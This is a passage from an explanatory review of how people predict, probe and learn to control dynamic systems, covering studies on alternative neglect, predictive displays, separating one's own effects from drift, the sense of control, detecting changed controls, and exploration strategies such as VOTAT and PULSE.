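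The fourth experiment is the most informative about training. After a short free exchange, 210 people practised one of the three tasks with feedback until they reached 65% correct, then answered questions on the other two without feedback. People who had practised control could also predict and explain, whether or not the middle message was visible. Practice in explanation helped with the other tasks only when the message was visible. According to the abstract, practice in prediction did not transfer, but the results section reports "discernible transfer to the control task". Prediction practice therefore did transfer, but much less than control practice.

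The experiment's exclusions make this asymmetry more convincing. Another 25 participants were excluded because they never reached 65%, of whom 16 were practising explanation, eight prediction and one control. The explanation and prediction groups therefore lost more of their weakest learners, which should have made their training look better than it was.

Both sets of experiments found that people who practise controlling a system can also predict its behaviour. The experiments differ on whether prediction helps with control, perhaps because the chatbot offered so few actions. Someone who can predict the chatbot's reaction to each of two emojis only has to pick the better one, which is far easier than finding the right doses of three hormones.

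### Ignoring the less likely possibilities

The hidden messages in the chatbot experiments show how people predict when they cannot see one of the system's states. Suppose the hard chatbot is in state 2, and a participant sends the same emoji twice without seeing the reply in between. The first emoji will most likely move the chatbot to state 0, but it may lead to state 3 instead. From state 0, the second emoji always returns the chatbot to state 2. From state 3, it sometimes moves the chatbot to state 0. When both routes are included, the chance that the chatbot ends up in state 0 is about 16%. A person who considers only the most likely middle state would put that chance at zero.

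Tikhonov and DeDeo call this habit alternative neglect. To find out whether people had it, they first calculated how strongly each participant's own experience favoured one answer over the other. They expressed this as R, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities (a different R from the measurement variance in the filter). They then assumed that people choose the favoured answer with this probability:

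e^(βR) / (e^(βR) + e^(−βR))

The number β measures how reliably a person uses the evidence. If β is 0, they are guessing. If β is 0.5, they choose the favoured answer 73% of the time when R is 1, and 88% of the time when R is 2. Calculating R in this way accounts for some questions being closer calls than others. In a simple count of correct answers, errors on close calls would look like poor reasoning.

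For each question with a hidden message, they calculated R once with all the possibilities and once with only the likeliest, as a shortcut. The shortcut fitted people's answers better for prediction, control and explanation with both chatbots, except for explanation with the easy one, where the full calculation fitted slightly better. The shortcut also gave similar values of β for all three tasks, which suggests that people were using the same internal model for each.

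In the predict-and-correct cycle, people who consider only the most likely possibility keep their best estimate but discard its variance. If operators do the same with continuous systems, which the chatbot experiments didn't test, they will be too sure of their forecasts and give new readings too little weight. For example, a fire chief who loses contact with the spotter plane might plan for the fire's most likely position and send nobody to the second most likely. However, Tikhonov and DeDeo suggest that this shortcut may sometimes work better in practice, because adding up every possibility takes effort and can lead to mistakes.

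### When a model stops predicting

An operator who doubts their own forecasts might reasonably stop making them and just react. *Hierarchies of Action Control* (Heinrich, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, used simulations to examine how this would affect learning.

The thesis is based on a computer game in which a spaceship moves steadily down the screen between two walls. A red bar marks in advance the stretches where a constant drift pushes the ship sideways and the steering keys stop working. Players therefore have to predict how far the ship will drift and line it up beforehand.

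Heinrich built a computer model of a player that forecast how the game would behave and adjusted its forecasts after each error. The model also tracked its own uncertainty, using a measure Heinrich had developed in a study of how much control players felt they had. In one version, high uncertainty switched off the forecasts when the model was choosing an action. This version learned slowly, never reached the level of human players and did not improve its internal representation of the game, because without forecasts it produced no useful prediction errors to learn from. Another version kept using its forecasts even when they were poor, and adjusted them based on the errors. It learned about as fast as people did and performed about as well.

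If the operator skips the first step of the predict-and-correct cycle, there is no prediction p to subtract from the reading, and so no error e. When a forecast is poor, the formula still uses it but raises the gain. An uncertain operator should likewise make a forecast but be quick to abandon it.

The result comes from one computer model of one game, and it doesn't show that people stop learning when they stop predicting. People can also find patterns in hindsight. The imaginary operator of the sugar factory, for example, had no clear expectation on the third trial but noticed afterwards that high and low outputs were alternating. Prediction errors don't guarantee control either. Osman and Speekenbrink's predictors saw an error on each of their 40 trials and still performed like beginners at the start of the control test.

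### Keeping the system predictable

Operators can also make a system easier to predict by changing how they act on it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on carrying a cup of coffee, where the hand controls the cup but does not fully control the coffee. Nasseroleslami, Hasson and Sternad (2014), in *Rhythmic Manipulation of Objects with Complex Dynamics*, replaced the coffee with a ball that rolled inside a virtual cup. Participants moved the cup with a robotic handle, which let them feel the ball pushing against the cup.

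The same movement of the cup can be easy or hard to predict, depending on how the ball starts. The researchers simulated a cup swinging 10 centimetres from side to side once a second, and recorded the force needed each time the cup reached the end of its path. When the ball started at an angle of about 57 degrees, the force was 4.1 newtons on every swing. When it started at about 23 degrees, the force varied irregularly between 1.4 and 6.6 newtons. When it started at 77 degrees on the other side, the force ranged from 30 newtons in one direction to almost 9 in the other. They summarised these differences with mutual information, a statistic that here measures how much knowing the cup's position reduces uncertainty about the force needed.

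Eight people then swung the cup between two targets in time with a metronome, for 50 trials of 45 seconds each. They could choose how far to move the cup and how to time it against the ball. With practice they made larger movements, which took more force and were less smooth but made the cup more predictable. This contradicts the common expectation from research on single movements that people minimise effort or jerkiness. However, the larger movements also reduced the effect of small mistakes in execution, so the participants may have been seeking a margin for error as much as predictability.

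In *Dynamical stability and mechanical impedance are optimized when manipulating uncertain dynamically complex objects*, Lokesh and Sternad (2025) made the cup's behaviour uncertain by varying the length of the pendulum that determined how the ball moved. The length was 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 metres, but the picture on the screen never changed. Twelve people used the cup both when the length stayed the same for a whole block of trials and when it changed at random from trial to trial. Before each trial they could jiggle the cup for as long as they liked, and then had to swing it steadily for 15 seconds.

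When the length was unpredictable, they spent longer jiggling and held the handle more tightly, although the net force they applied to the cup stayed the same. Jiggling let them learn about the cup and move the ball into a good starting position. Grip tightness served as a measure of arm stiffness, and a stiff arm absorbs unexpected pushes. The starting angles and speeds they chose fitted the goal of keeping the ball and cup in a steady rhythm better than the goal of using little force or a smooth force. Lokesh and Sternad argue that stability reduces people's dependence on feedback, which travels slowly along the nerves and can be misinterpreted when a person's internal model is too simple.

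Both experiments were small and concerned movements lasting about a second. But drivers do something similar when they slow down on an icy road, giving up speed so that they can predict how the car will behave. Operators of slower systems may do the same, and an observer who judged them by output or effort alone would mistake this for poor control.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display does some of the forecasting for the operator. Typically, a computer runs a model of the system forward from its current state, faster than real time, and shows the result as a continuation of the current reading. The operator of a chemical reactor, for example, might see the temperature it will reach in ten minutes if nobody touches the controls. They can then try a change, look at the new forecast and revise the change before its effects arrive. Goillau saw such displays as a way to make up for people's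 limited ability to predict complex responses while leaving them a meaningful job.

A simpler kind of display extends the recent trend in a straight line, which can mislead. In the system that Funke describes, a single push on input A makes output Z rise from 0 to 30, then to 37, and then fall to about 33. The straight-line display would forecast 60 after the first rise and 44 after the second, while a display that ran the correct equations would forecast 37 and about 33.

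According to Goillau, the evidence overwhelmingly supported the claim that predictive displays make control easier. But most of it came from simulations of military systems and vehicles, and by 1978 few such displays were in use outside the laboratory. In a simulation, experimenters can build the display from the same equations as the system it forecasts. The results are therefore stronger evidence that accurate forecasts help than that the computers in a real plant can produce them. Goillau expected performance to depend on factors including the uncertainty of the inputs, how far ahead the display predicted, how often it updated and how accurate its model was.

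In Funke's system, an error in the display's model can make an operator miss the target. Suppose the designer left the link from Y to Z out of the model. When Z is at 30, the display forecasts that it will drop to 27. An operator who wants 27 will leave both inputs at zero, and Z will rise to 37. With the correct forecast, they would have set B to 5 and reached the target. One step later Y has returned to zero, so the display is right again. The fault is hard to find because the forecasts are wrong only right after someone has used A.

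An operator who sees only the latest forecast may miss this pattern and attribute the error to chance. The pattern would be easier to spot if the display showed past forecasts next to the actual outcomes.

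## Telling the effects of one's own actions from other changes

A prediction error shows that a forecast was wrong but not why. To correct the right thing, operators need to know how much of a change they caused and how much would have happened anyway. A single observation can't settle this, even in a very simple system. Suppose that on each step

change = b × input + drift

where b is the strength of the input and drift is the environmental change. The operator sets the input to 2 and the output rises by 7. The input may be strong and the drift weak (b = 3, drift 1), or the input may be weaker and the drift stronger (b = 2, drift 3). Every pair of numbers for which 2b + drift = 7 fits equally well, and repeating the same input only produces another 7. But if the operator leaves the input at 0 for one step, any change that remains is drift. A rise of 1 means that b is 3, and a rise of 3 means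 that b is 2.

Another input would also work, since an input of 4 would raise the output by 13 in one case and by 11 in the other. If there is noise, the two inputs need to be far apart. When random steps shift each reading by about 1, comparing one trial at 0 with one at 2 typically gives an estimate of b that is off by 0.7, which is too rough to tell 2 from 3 reliably. Comparing 0 with 10 reduces the typical error to 0.14. If the system has several inputs, changing only one at a time also helps. In *How people learn about causal influence when there are many possible causes*, this made it easier for participants to identify positive and negative influences.

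Setting the input to zero can be dangerous, for example if a pilot lets go of the controls in a gust to see what the aircraft does by itself. It can also mislead, because earlier actions may still affect the output. In Funke's system with two inputs, the output Z rose from 30 to 37 on a step when both inputs were zero, because of an earlier push on input A. An operator who used that step to measure drift would have mistaken the effect of their own action for environmental change. They would need to wait until the effect of the push had worn off, and the drift might change in the meantime.

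### How good control hides its own effects

The problem gets harder when the operator is skilled. Suppose b is 2 and the drift varies from step to step, but the operator predicts each disturbance and cancels it.

| Step | Drift | Input | Change in output (2 × input + drift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the inputs and the output would see the inputs vary while the output stayed constant. A system with no drift, whose inputs had no effect, would produce the same record.

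This can happen even when the operator doesn't foresee the disturbances. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that could sense only the output, which was the sum of the controller's action and a random disturbance. The controller adjusted its action at a rate proportional to the difference between the output and the target. It responded within about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance took about a second to change. The table shows the correlations over 1,000 simulated seconds. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities have an exact straight-line relation, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

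| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Action and output | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | Yes | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 in this simulation as indistinguishable from zero. Variables with a direct causal link therefore show no detectable correlation. The only strong correlation is between the disturbance and the action, although the disturbance affects the action only through the output.

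Collecting more data would not help. Because the controller changes its action in proportion to the error, the output always reflects how fast the action is changing. A quantity that goes up and down within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change in the long run, because it passes through the same values in both directions. Kennaway uses this result to challenge a common assumption in statistical methods for finding causes, roughly that a cause and its effect will be correlated.

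A manager who studied the records of a well-run plant could wrongly conclude that the operators' adjustments made no difference. Changing the target can help prevent this mistake. When Kennaway varied the target as well as the disturbance, the correlation between action and output rose to 0.72. Operators can likewise reveal their own influence by occasionally aiming for a slightly different output, although this means spending some time away from the best output.

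Operators who already know b can use a steady output to measure the disturbance, because the drift must equal −b × input when the output isn't moving. A driver can judge a crosswind this way, from how far they have to hold the wheel to one side. Kennaway's controller was far more precise than a person would be, leaving errors only about a twenty-third the size of the disturbance. People react late and imprecisely, so their records contain more evidence of what their actions do. But they can learn less from controlling the output as they get better at holding it steady.

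### Comparing predictions with and without the action

There is a more general way for people to estimate their influence. They can predict the next state from the present state alone, then predict it again from the state and their action together. If knowing the action improves the prediction, the action matters. Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, expressed this as an estimate of control, Ω, which changes after each observation:

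new Ω = Ω + α × (P(next state | state, action) − P(next state | state) − Ω)

P is the probability that the person gave to the state that followed, and α sets how quickly the estimate changes. In the task, participants flew between three islands on coloured planes. Suppose the green plane flies from the lighthouse island to the volcano 90% of the time and the pink plane 5% of the time. Someone who takes each plane equally often would put the chance of reaching the volcano at 47.5% if they ignored which plane they took, but at 90% if they considered that it was green. The difference is 0.425. If α is 0.2 and the estimate starts at zero, it rises to 0.085 after one green flight to the volcano and to 0.153 after two. If the choice of plane didn't affect the destination, the difference would be zero and the estimate would stay at zero.

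This method fails if people always do the same thing in the same situation. If a traveller always takes the green plane from the lighthouse, considering the plane doesn't improve their prediction, even if they have full control. Raab and colleagues give the example of a girl who gets dessert at home for behaving well at the table. If she always behaves well at a friend's house too, she'll never find out that the friend's parents serve dessert regardless.

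The participants were 30 children (aged 8–12), 30 adolescents (13–17) and 30 adults (18–25). On each of 360 flights, they chose between two planes. One pilot flew to an island that depended on the plane's colour, while the other followed a fixed route whatever the colour. The pilots swapped eleven times without participants being told. Both pilots followed their rules on 90% of flights in half of the task and on 80% in the other half, so participants couldn't detect a loss of control just by noticing that the flights had become less predictable.

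Participants had learned both rules beforehand, so they could work out which pilot was flying. But only one of the two planes offered could show them which, because the other would go to the same island with either pilot. After every six flights, participants predicted where two of the planes would go next and said which pilot they thought was flying. Raab and colleagues fitted four models to the predictions.

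| Model | Basis for predicting the next island |
|---|---|
| Spectator | The current island only |
| Actor | The current island and the chosen plane |
| Learned Transition Structure | Both of the above, weighted by the estimate of control, with probabilities learned from the flights |
| Task Set | The same combination, but using the rules that participants had learned beforehand |

The Task Set model best described an estimated 80% of participants. Even the youngest participants performed well above chance, and accuracy improved with age. Children were more likely than older participants to fit the Spectator model, which leaves out one's own actions.

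Older participants also made better use of the revealing plane. In the half of the sample that chose it most often, on 71% of flights on average, accuracy at naming the pilot rose clearly with age. In the other half, which chose it on 40% of flights, accuracy did not improve significantly with age. Simulations suggest that children might choose more randomly because always taking the revealing plane helped only the Task Set model, while the other three models performed better with random choices. Better working memory accounted for part of the improvement with age, but the study tested each person only once, so it can't show how an individual's ability develops.

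An operator who takes over an unfamiliar plant has a harder job, because they must learn the rules as well as work out which one applies. The Learned Transition Structure model is closest to that situation, and it was the best fit for only two participants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can test whether they have control when they already know how the system would behave with and without it, but much weaker evidence about whether they can do so when they must also learn the rules.

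### Feeling in control

People solve a version of this problem every time they move. When they turn their eyes, the image on the retina shifts but the room seems to stay still. But if they push gently on the side of one eye with a finger, the room seems to jump. The usual explanation is that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, and attributes only the shift it did not predict to the outside world. Psychologists call this the comparator model, and many have used it to explain why people feel that their movements are their own.

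The same comparison can work for a machine once the operator has learned what its controls do. An experienced driver notices at once when the car responds oddly to the wheel. The comparison works less well when the result takes an hour to appear, or when other people are adjusting the same process. A more basic weakness is that an outcome can match a prediction even when the action didn't cause it. If production is already rising, an operator who turns a disconnected dial and expects a rise will see one. To discover that the dial does nothing, they would have to compare this prediction with one that leaves the dial out, as in the calculation of Ω.

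People's sense of control over a machine also depends on things other than its responses. Heinrich describes an experiment by Giersiepen and colleagues in which 50 people steered a simulated spaceship along a path. Random interference with the steering made them feel less in control, as the comparator model predicts. The experimenters also secretly manipulated the feedback participants received after each trial. Positive feedback raised their sense of control and negative feedback lowered it, but negative feedback had the stronger effect.

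Heinrich then studied how this feeling changes from trial to trial, using the game in which the steering keys stop working while the ship drifts sideways. Each level had four of these drift sections, and hitting a wall or an obstacle ended the level. Before each trial, 26 participants rated how well they expected to do on a scale from 1 to 7, and afterwards they rated how much control they had felt. They completed only 24% of trials on average. They felt more in control when they had expected to do well and when they got through more sections, and less in control when they crashed. Feeling more in control on one trial also led them to expect to do better on the next.

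Heinrich modelled felt control as a belief that people update:

predicted rating = (previous rating + w × sections completed) / (1 + w)

The weight w shows how much a person relies on their latest performance, which depends on how many sections they completed and whether they crashed. Heinrich estimated w separately for each participant. If someone's last rating was 5 and they then completed two sections, the model predicts a rating of 3.5 when w is 1 and 2.75 when w is 3.

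Ratings go up to 7, but the number of sections stops at 4. Unless the section count is rescaled, the formula oddly predicts that a player who felt fairly in control (5) and then completed a whole level will feel slightly less in control afterwards (4.5 if w is 1). The model's predictions were typically off by 0.87 points on the seven-point scale. It missed sudden shifts, such as when a success soon after a crash seemed to make people rely much more on their performance. Heinrich suggests that a better model would give more weight to surprising results. Participants also differed greatly in their ratings and in how much weight they gave to performance, and personality tests did not explain these differences.

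Completing a drift section depended on how players had lined up the ship beforehand, and sometimes on luck. The model weights a lucky pass the same as a well-planned one. If people do the same, their sense of control rises and falls with their success, and it will be too high whenever changes in the environment happen to help them. The imaginary operator who hit the sugar factory's target with the help of a random step would overestimate their control in this way.

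An illusion of control is a belief that one is influencing an outcome when one is not. Raab and colleagues found signs of a bias towards this belief at every age. Participants were more accurate when they had control than when they didn't, and they needed more revealing flights to recognise that they lacked control. However, a rule that links each colour to an island may be easier to apply than a route, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

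Such a bias may help someone who is still exploring an unfamiliar situation. People who believe they have no influence tend to stop trying things, so they never get evidence that they are wrong. Raab and colleagues cite research on learned helplessness, in which experience of uncontrollable events led to less exploration in new situations. People who wrongly believe they have influence keep acting, and can discover their mistake if they sometimes vary what they do or do nothing.

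Comparing one's best action with doing nothing is also a practical way to decide where control is worth exerting. Heinrich reports simulations in which an artificial player had to manage two spaceship games but could see and steer only one at a time. It decided when to switch using its prediction errors and an estimate of how much better its best action would be than doing nothing. In nearly all conditions, it did better than artificial players without these signals, and better than people.

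### Noise, lasting change or one's own mistake

An operator who knows b and the drift can still predict the output wrongly. Suppose they have established that b is 3 and the drift is 1. They set the input to 2 and expect a rise of 7, but the output rises by 10. The next trial can help them find out why.

| Explanation for the rise of 10 | Next change if input is 2 | Next change if input is 0 |
|---|---|---|
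| Noise added 3 on this trial only | about 7 | about 1 |
| The drift has risen from 1 to 4 | 10 | 4 |
| The input is stronger than the operator thought (b = 4.5) | 10 | 1 |
| The operator set the input to 3 by mistake | 7 | 1 |

Operators can separate lasting causes from temporary ones by repeating the input. If the cause is lasting, they can then set the input to zero to see whether it lies in the drift or in their idea of what the input does. Neither trial can distinguish noise from a mistake in making the input, so operators also have to check what they actually did. This is a practical reason for Osman's advice that people monitor their own actions as well as the system.

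Every reading contains some noise, so one more trial is rarely conclusive. Mushtaq and colleagues describe a theory by Yu and Dayan that distinguishes expected from unexpected uncertainty. Uncertainty is expected when people know that a predictor is unreliable and its unreliability is stable. In a city where most drivers ignore the traffic rules, for example, one more driver running a red light is no reason to change one's mind about how well the rules predict what drivers will do. Uncertainty is unexpected when conditions have changed and earlier predictions no longer hold, as when a pilot meets turbulence that nobody forecast.

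How fast the operator should learn depends on which of these they face. Suppose they correct their estimate of the drift by a fixed share of each error, and noise typically shifts each reading by 1.

| Share of each error used | Average estimate five steps after the drift jumps from 1 to 4 | Typical error from noise if the drift never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.58 |

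The slow learner is more accurate as long as nothing changes, but its estimate is still far from the true value five steps after the jump. The fast learner has almost completely caught up by then, but at other times it keeps adjusting to noise. If the drift only changes in occasional large jumps, the best approach is to learn slowly until an error is too large to be noise, then learn quickly for a few steps. If the drift increases a little on every step, a steady, moderate learning speed is better, because no single error would stand out from the noise.

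People may also need to learn at different speeds in different parts of the same environment. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, the task involved crabs at six locations around an island. The best initial learning rate at each location depended on how much the crabs' average position varied between visits and how widely they scattered around it. If the average varied a lot and the crabs stayed close to it, a single crab was a good guide to where the others were. The same trade-off sets the gain when an operator combines a prediction with a reading.

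In *Learning in a changing environment*, Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) report three experiments in which people predicted an outcome from several cues while the relations between them changed, either abruptly or gradually. Participants adapted to both kinds of change and had good insight into what they had learned. An ideal learner would adapt to the two kinds in qualitatively different ways, but the study found no evidence that people did. People might still be able to do this if they knew which kind of change to expect.

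Operators may miss a lasting change in a system if nobody has told them that such a change is possible, even if they can see evidence of it. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, studied choices in a setting that could change suddenly. When they repeated the experiment with instructions that left participants unsure how the setting worked, the participants never realised that it was changing suddenly, and their choices showed no sign that they were weighing the probability of such a change. A simpler model that learned only from rewards, without representing the environment, explained their choices equally well.

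### When the controls start to work differently

A change in what the controls do may be the hardest to recognise, because the operator then bases every action on a false assumption. This can happen in an aircraft or car when a part fails. Research from the 1960s divides the pilot's response into three stages: detecting that something has changed, identifying the new behaviour and adapting to it. Until pilots detect the change, they keep making corrections that suited the vehicle before the failure, which may make the error worse.

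van Ham, Pool and Mulder (2022), in *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error*, timed the detection stage. Six students with experience of similar tasks used a side stick to keep a simulated aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose, on a moving target. At first, holding the stick over changed the pitch at a roughly constant rate. At some point in each 95-second run this changed, and holding the stick over made the pitch change faster and faster. The students had to press a button when they noticed.

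The students took a median of 6.6 seconds to detect the change, including the time needed to press the button. Over 96 runs, they raised three false alarms and missed the change completely once. A pilot in service would probably do worse, because the students had practised with this change and were watching for it.

Van Ham and colleagues then looked for a rule that would predict these detections. The best rule was that people detect a change when the tracking error, or its rate of change, reaches 3.9 times its normal standard deviation. A much lower limit would have caused constant false alarms, because ordinary tracking errors often reach two standard deviations. A limit proposed in 1969 was so high that it would have missed 93% of the changes.

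| Timing of detection | Students (% of runs) | Rule (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 6 | 9 |
| 2.2 to 7.4 seconds after the change | 50 | 47 |
| Later | 43 | 32 |
| Never | 1 | 12 |

The rule reproduces the overall pattern fairly well, but van Ham and colleagues chose the limit to fit these same runs. The totals also don't show whether the rule and the student reacted at the same moment in any particular run.

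In a 1964 study they cite, people generally completed all three stages in 2 to 5 seconds, depending on the change. The students took longer than that just to report that something had happened. The changes in the two studies may not have been equally hard to detect. People may also begin to adjust their movements before they are sure enough to press a button, but the 2022 experiment did not time the adjustment.

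How quickly the students detected a change also depended on what the target was doing at the time, and all of them were quick in some conditions and slow in others. One likely reason is that a change in the controls only shows when someone uses them. If b changes, the resulting prediction error is the input multiplied by the difference between the new and old values of b, so an input of zero produces no error. An operator who has left a valve alone for hours may only discover that it has jammed when they next need to turn it.

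## How people learn: exploring, watching and pursuing a target

An operator could discover a jammed valve sooner by turning it a little from time to time, but if the valve works, each test pushes the output off target. This is the trade-off between exploring a system and exploiting what one already knows about it. To see when exploring is worthwhile, suppose the output changes by b × input on each step, and the operator knows only that b is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The output is on target now, and the target will stay the same for one more step and then rise by 12.

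| What the operator does first | Error on this step | Error when the target rises |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the input at 0 | 0 | 8 if b is 1, 0 if b is 3 (average 4) |
| Tries an input of 1 | 1 if b is 1, 3 if b is 3 (average 2) | 0 |

An operator who waits has to respond to the new target without knowing b. Their best input is 4, which is right if b is 3 but leaves the output 8 short if b is 1. An operator who first tries an input of 1 sees the output move by 1 or by 3, so they know b in time to calculate the right input. On average, this probe adds an error of 2 and avoids a later error of 4. If the target weren't going to move, the probe would add the same error and avoid none. A smaller probe would add less error, but noise could hide its effect.

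The operator who waits also learns b, one step later, from the result of their guess. Exploring on purpose is therefore worthwhile only if learning b sooner prevents a serious error.

Engineers call this problem dual control, because the operator has to manage their own knowledge as well as the state of the system. Schulz, Klenske and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic exploration in human adaptive control*, note that an exact solution is generally infeasible. It would have to account for what the operator might learn from each possible action and how that would change all later actions.

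The best way to explore also depends on how much time is left. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) derives a policy for exploring an unknown system within a fixed number of steps and shows that it is optimal, or nearly so, in most of six examples. The policy changes as time runs out because some states restrict what can happen next. The extreme case is an absorbing state, which the system can never leave. An emergency shutdown during a trial run is nearly an absorbing state, so a test action that might cause one does more harm at the start of the run than at the end, when there is little left to learn.

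### Exploring when mistakes are free

Schulz and colleagues used a sailing game to test whether people time their exploration sensibly. On each of 40 trials, a boat moved one step to the right and the player chose its angle. A current pushed the boat off course, mostly upwards, and its strength depended on the boat's position. Players could earn up to 100 points per trial by staying in calm water. The colours on the map showed how large the penalty for an error would be at each location.

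The 61 players in the first experiment began with ten trials on which errors carried a moderate penalty. One group then had ten trials with no penalty, followed by 20 with a very high penalty. The other group had the 20 high-penalty trials first and the ten penalty-free trials last. A player who always acted on their best current estimate would have no reason to vary their steering more when errors carried no penalty. A strategic player would experiment during the penalty-free trials, but only if the high-penalty trials were still to come.

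The players with early free trials varied their angles more during those trials than the other group did in its free trials at the end. They also scored about 3 points more per trial over the whole game. However, the other group had practiced for 20 more trials before its free trials began, so it may have steered more steadily because its players had improved.

A strategic player who faced the expensive trials first would also have experimented during the opening ten trials, despite the moderate cost, but the players in that group varied their angles no more than the others. People seem to have explored when it was free and largely stopped when it had a cost. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this may have been reasonable, because people learn and steer less precisely than the benchmark algorithm and so gain less from a costly probe. A less favourable explanation is that people overlook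 what they could learn from a probe. *Dynamics of decision-making* reports that Knox and colleagues found this in another task, where people learned from their choices but did not consider the long-term value of the information.

In a second experiment, 46 people had a long free stretch before a difficult route that went either up and then down, or down and then up. On average, players who would have to go up first rehearsed the route. The others stayed close to a straight line, although early on they chose more downward angles than the first group. These results are hard to interpret because the current carried even passive players upwards, so some of what looked like rehearsal may have been drift.

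### Changing one thing, or nothing

How much people learn from exploring also depends on which tests they choose. When a system has several inputs, the standard advice is to change one at a time, a strategy psychologists call VOTAT ("vary one thing at a time"). PISA 2012, an international school test, included a problem with a simulated climate control unit. According to *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data*, students who used VOTAT did better both on that problem and on problem solving overall. The problem was designed to require VOTAT, so the link with overall performance is more informative.

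Varying one thing at a time (VOTAT) shows which outputs an input affects, but it can make the effect hard to interpret if the system has after-effects. In Funke's system with inputs A and B, an operator can keep B at zero and either hold A at 10 or set it to 10 once and then return it to zero.

| Step | Z if A stays at 10 | Z if A returns to 0 after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 67 | 37 |
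| 3 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 130 | 30 |

Each value in the middle column combines the effect of the latest push with what remains of the earlier ones, while the right-hand column shows the effect of a single push over time. Subtracting each value in the middle column from the next gives almost exactly the numbers on the right, so both probes contain the same information. With the short push, the operator doesn't have to do the subtraction, and Z moves much less.

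Schoppek and Fischer (2017), in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, call this short push the PULSE strategy. They gave 165 people two kinds of control task, in different orders. In MicroDYN, the system moved to its next state only when the participant clicked, while in Dynamis2 it did so every second, whether or not the participant had acted. Practice with MicroDYN improved performance on Dynamis2, but not the other way around.

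Schoppek and Fischer expected VOTAT to explain the transfer, but the benefit was instead associated with PULSE, the strategy of setting all the inputs back to zero and watching. This makes sense for a system that keeps changing by itself, because an operator needs to know what it will do if left alone. But they examined PULSE only after seeing that VOTAT didn't explain the result, so the finding needs a new experiment designed to test it.

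Repeating a setting is another useful probe, but operators can easily misread the result. The imaginary operator of the sugar factory hired 900 workers twice and got 11,000 tons the first time and 7,000 the second. The outputs differed mostly because the previous output had changed, and only a little because of noise. To measure the noise alone, the operator would have had to return the factory to its earlier state before hiring 900 workers again.

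Recent experiments outside control tasks suggest that people probe systematically without much prompting. In *Task-space dimensions guide human exploration in complex environments*, a 2026 study of learning from rewards, participants concentrated on one feature of the options at a time. Those who had practised on problems with few features used this strategy more on harder ones, and did better. In *Human Exploration in Complex Problem-Solving Tasks*, a 2025 study, 263 people tried to open a puzzle called the Lockbox, and those for whom each interaction took more effort were more efficient. Perhaps they thought more before each move. If so, making probes take more effort can improve their quality as well as reduce their number. The sailing game measured only how much people varied their steering, not the quality of their probes.

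### Learning with a target and without one

A series of experiments suggests that it can be a mistake to give trainees a target from the start, as usually happens. *Factors Mediating the Success of Observation-based Problem Solving* (Osman, 2007) describes the simulated water tank that Burns and Vollmeyer used in 2002. Its inputs are salt, carbon and lime, and its outputs are oxygen, chlorine concentration and temperature. Each link between an input and an output adds the input's value plus a constant to the output. For example, setting carbon to 100 raises the temperature from 1,000 to 1,104 and the chlorine concentration from 500 to 599.5.

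Some participants had the non-specific goal of exploring the system. Others had the specific goal of learning about it while reaching and holding particular output values. When both groups later had to control the tank, the group that had started with the specific goal did worse. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, a 2020 article, summarises related findings that people with narrow goals learn less about a system's structure and make less use of strategies such as VOTAT and PULSE.

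*Goal Specificity and Learning* reviews several explanations for this effect. According to cognitive load theory, keeping track of the distance to a target leaves less attention for learning. Burns and Vollmeyer preferred dual-space theory, which treats learning a skill as a kind of scientific research. Learners search among possible hypotheses about the system and possible experiments on it. In this theory, a specific goal keeps them choosing actions that might reach the target, without using the results to test their hypotheses. Goal appropriateness theory holds that either a specific or a nonspecific goal can help learning.

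Osman varied the goal and the testing of hypotheses separately. During training, 64 students watched 12 trials instead of operating the tank themselves. The cover story was that a worker was entering settings to check the system. Students with a specific goal judged how well the worker reached and held the target values. The experimenter also told one group to predict the outputs and use the results to correct their knowledge, and another to avoid making predictions. Everyone then controlled the tank in two tests of six trials each.

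| Goal while watching | Instruction about predictions | Typical error in control, relative to the best group |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the worker against targets | Make and check them | 1.0 |
| Watch how the system works | None | 1.1 |
| Watch how the system works | Avoid them | 1.5 |
| Judge the worker against targets | None | 1.6 |

The differences between the top two rows and between the bottom two were small and not significant. The groups in the top two rows also knew more about which inputs affected which outputs, scoring about 0.28 higher on a scale with a maximum of 1.

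Without instructions about predictions, the group with a specific goal did worse, as usual. But the instructions could remove the disadvantage of a specific goal or the advantage of a non-specific one. This fits dual-space theory well. It is harder to reconcile with a simple version of cognitive load theory, because the best group had the most to do. However, participants could study each trial for as long as they liked, which would have made a heavy load easier to manage. Osman varied only the instructions and had no direct record of what people were thinking as they watched.

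"Find out how it works" and "reach 700" differ in type as well as specificity, since the first is a learning goal and the second is a performance goal. *The goal specificity effect on strategy use and instructional efficiency* (2011) criticises earlier studies for testing only one type of goal or mixing up the type of goal with its specificity. Burns and Vollmeyer's comparison doesn't show whether a specific learning goal, such as finding out whether lime affects the temperature, would help or hurt a trainee.

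Exploring without a specific goal can also hinder learning. In *When the goal gets in the way* (2009), participants learned a rule from examples of scales, some of which obscured the rule. These misleading examples led people with a non-specific goal, but not those with a specific one, to fixate on wrong hypotheses. People with a specific goal did better on difficult problems. When a system is hard to understand, a target may help learners see that their current idea doesn't work.

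The water tank also favours exploration because its outputs stay where they are unless someone changes an input, and mistakes in training have no consequences. In a real plant, exploring for even a dozen trials could ruin a batch, so these results are a better guide to training on a simulator than to learning on the job.

### Learning by watching someone else

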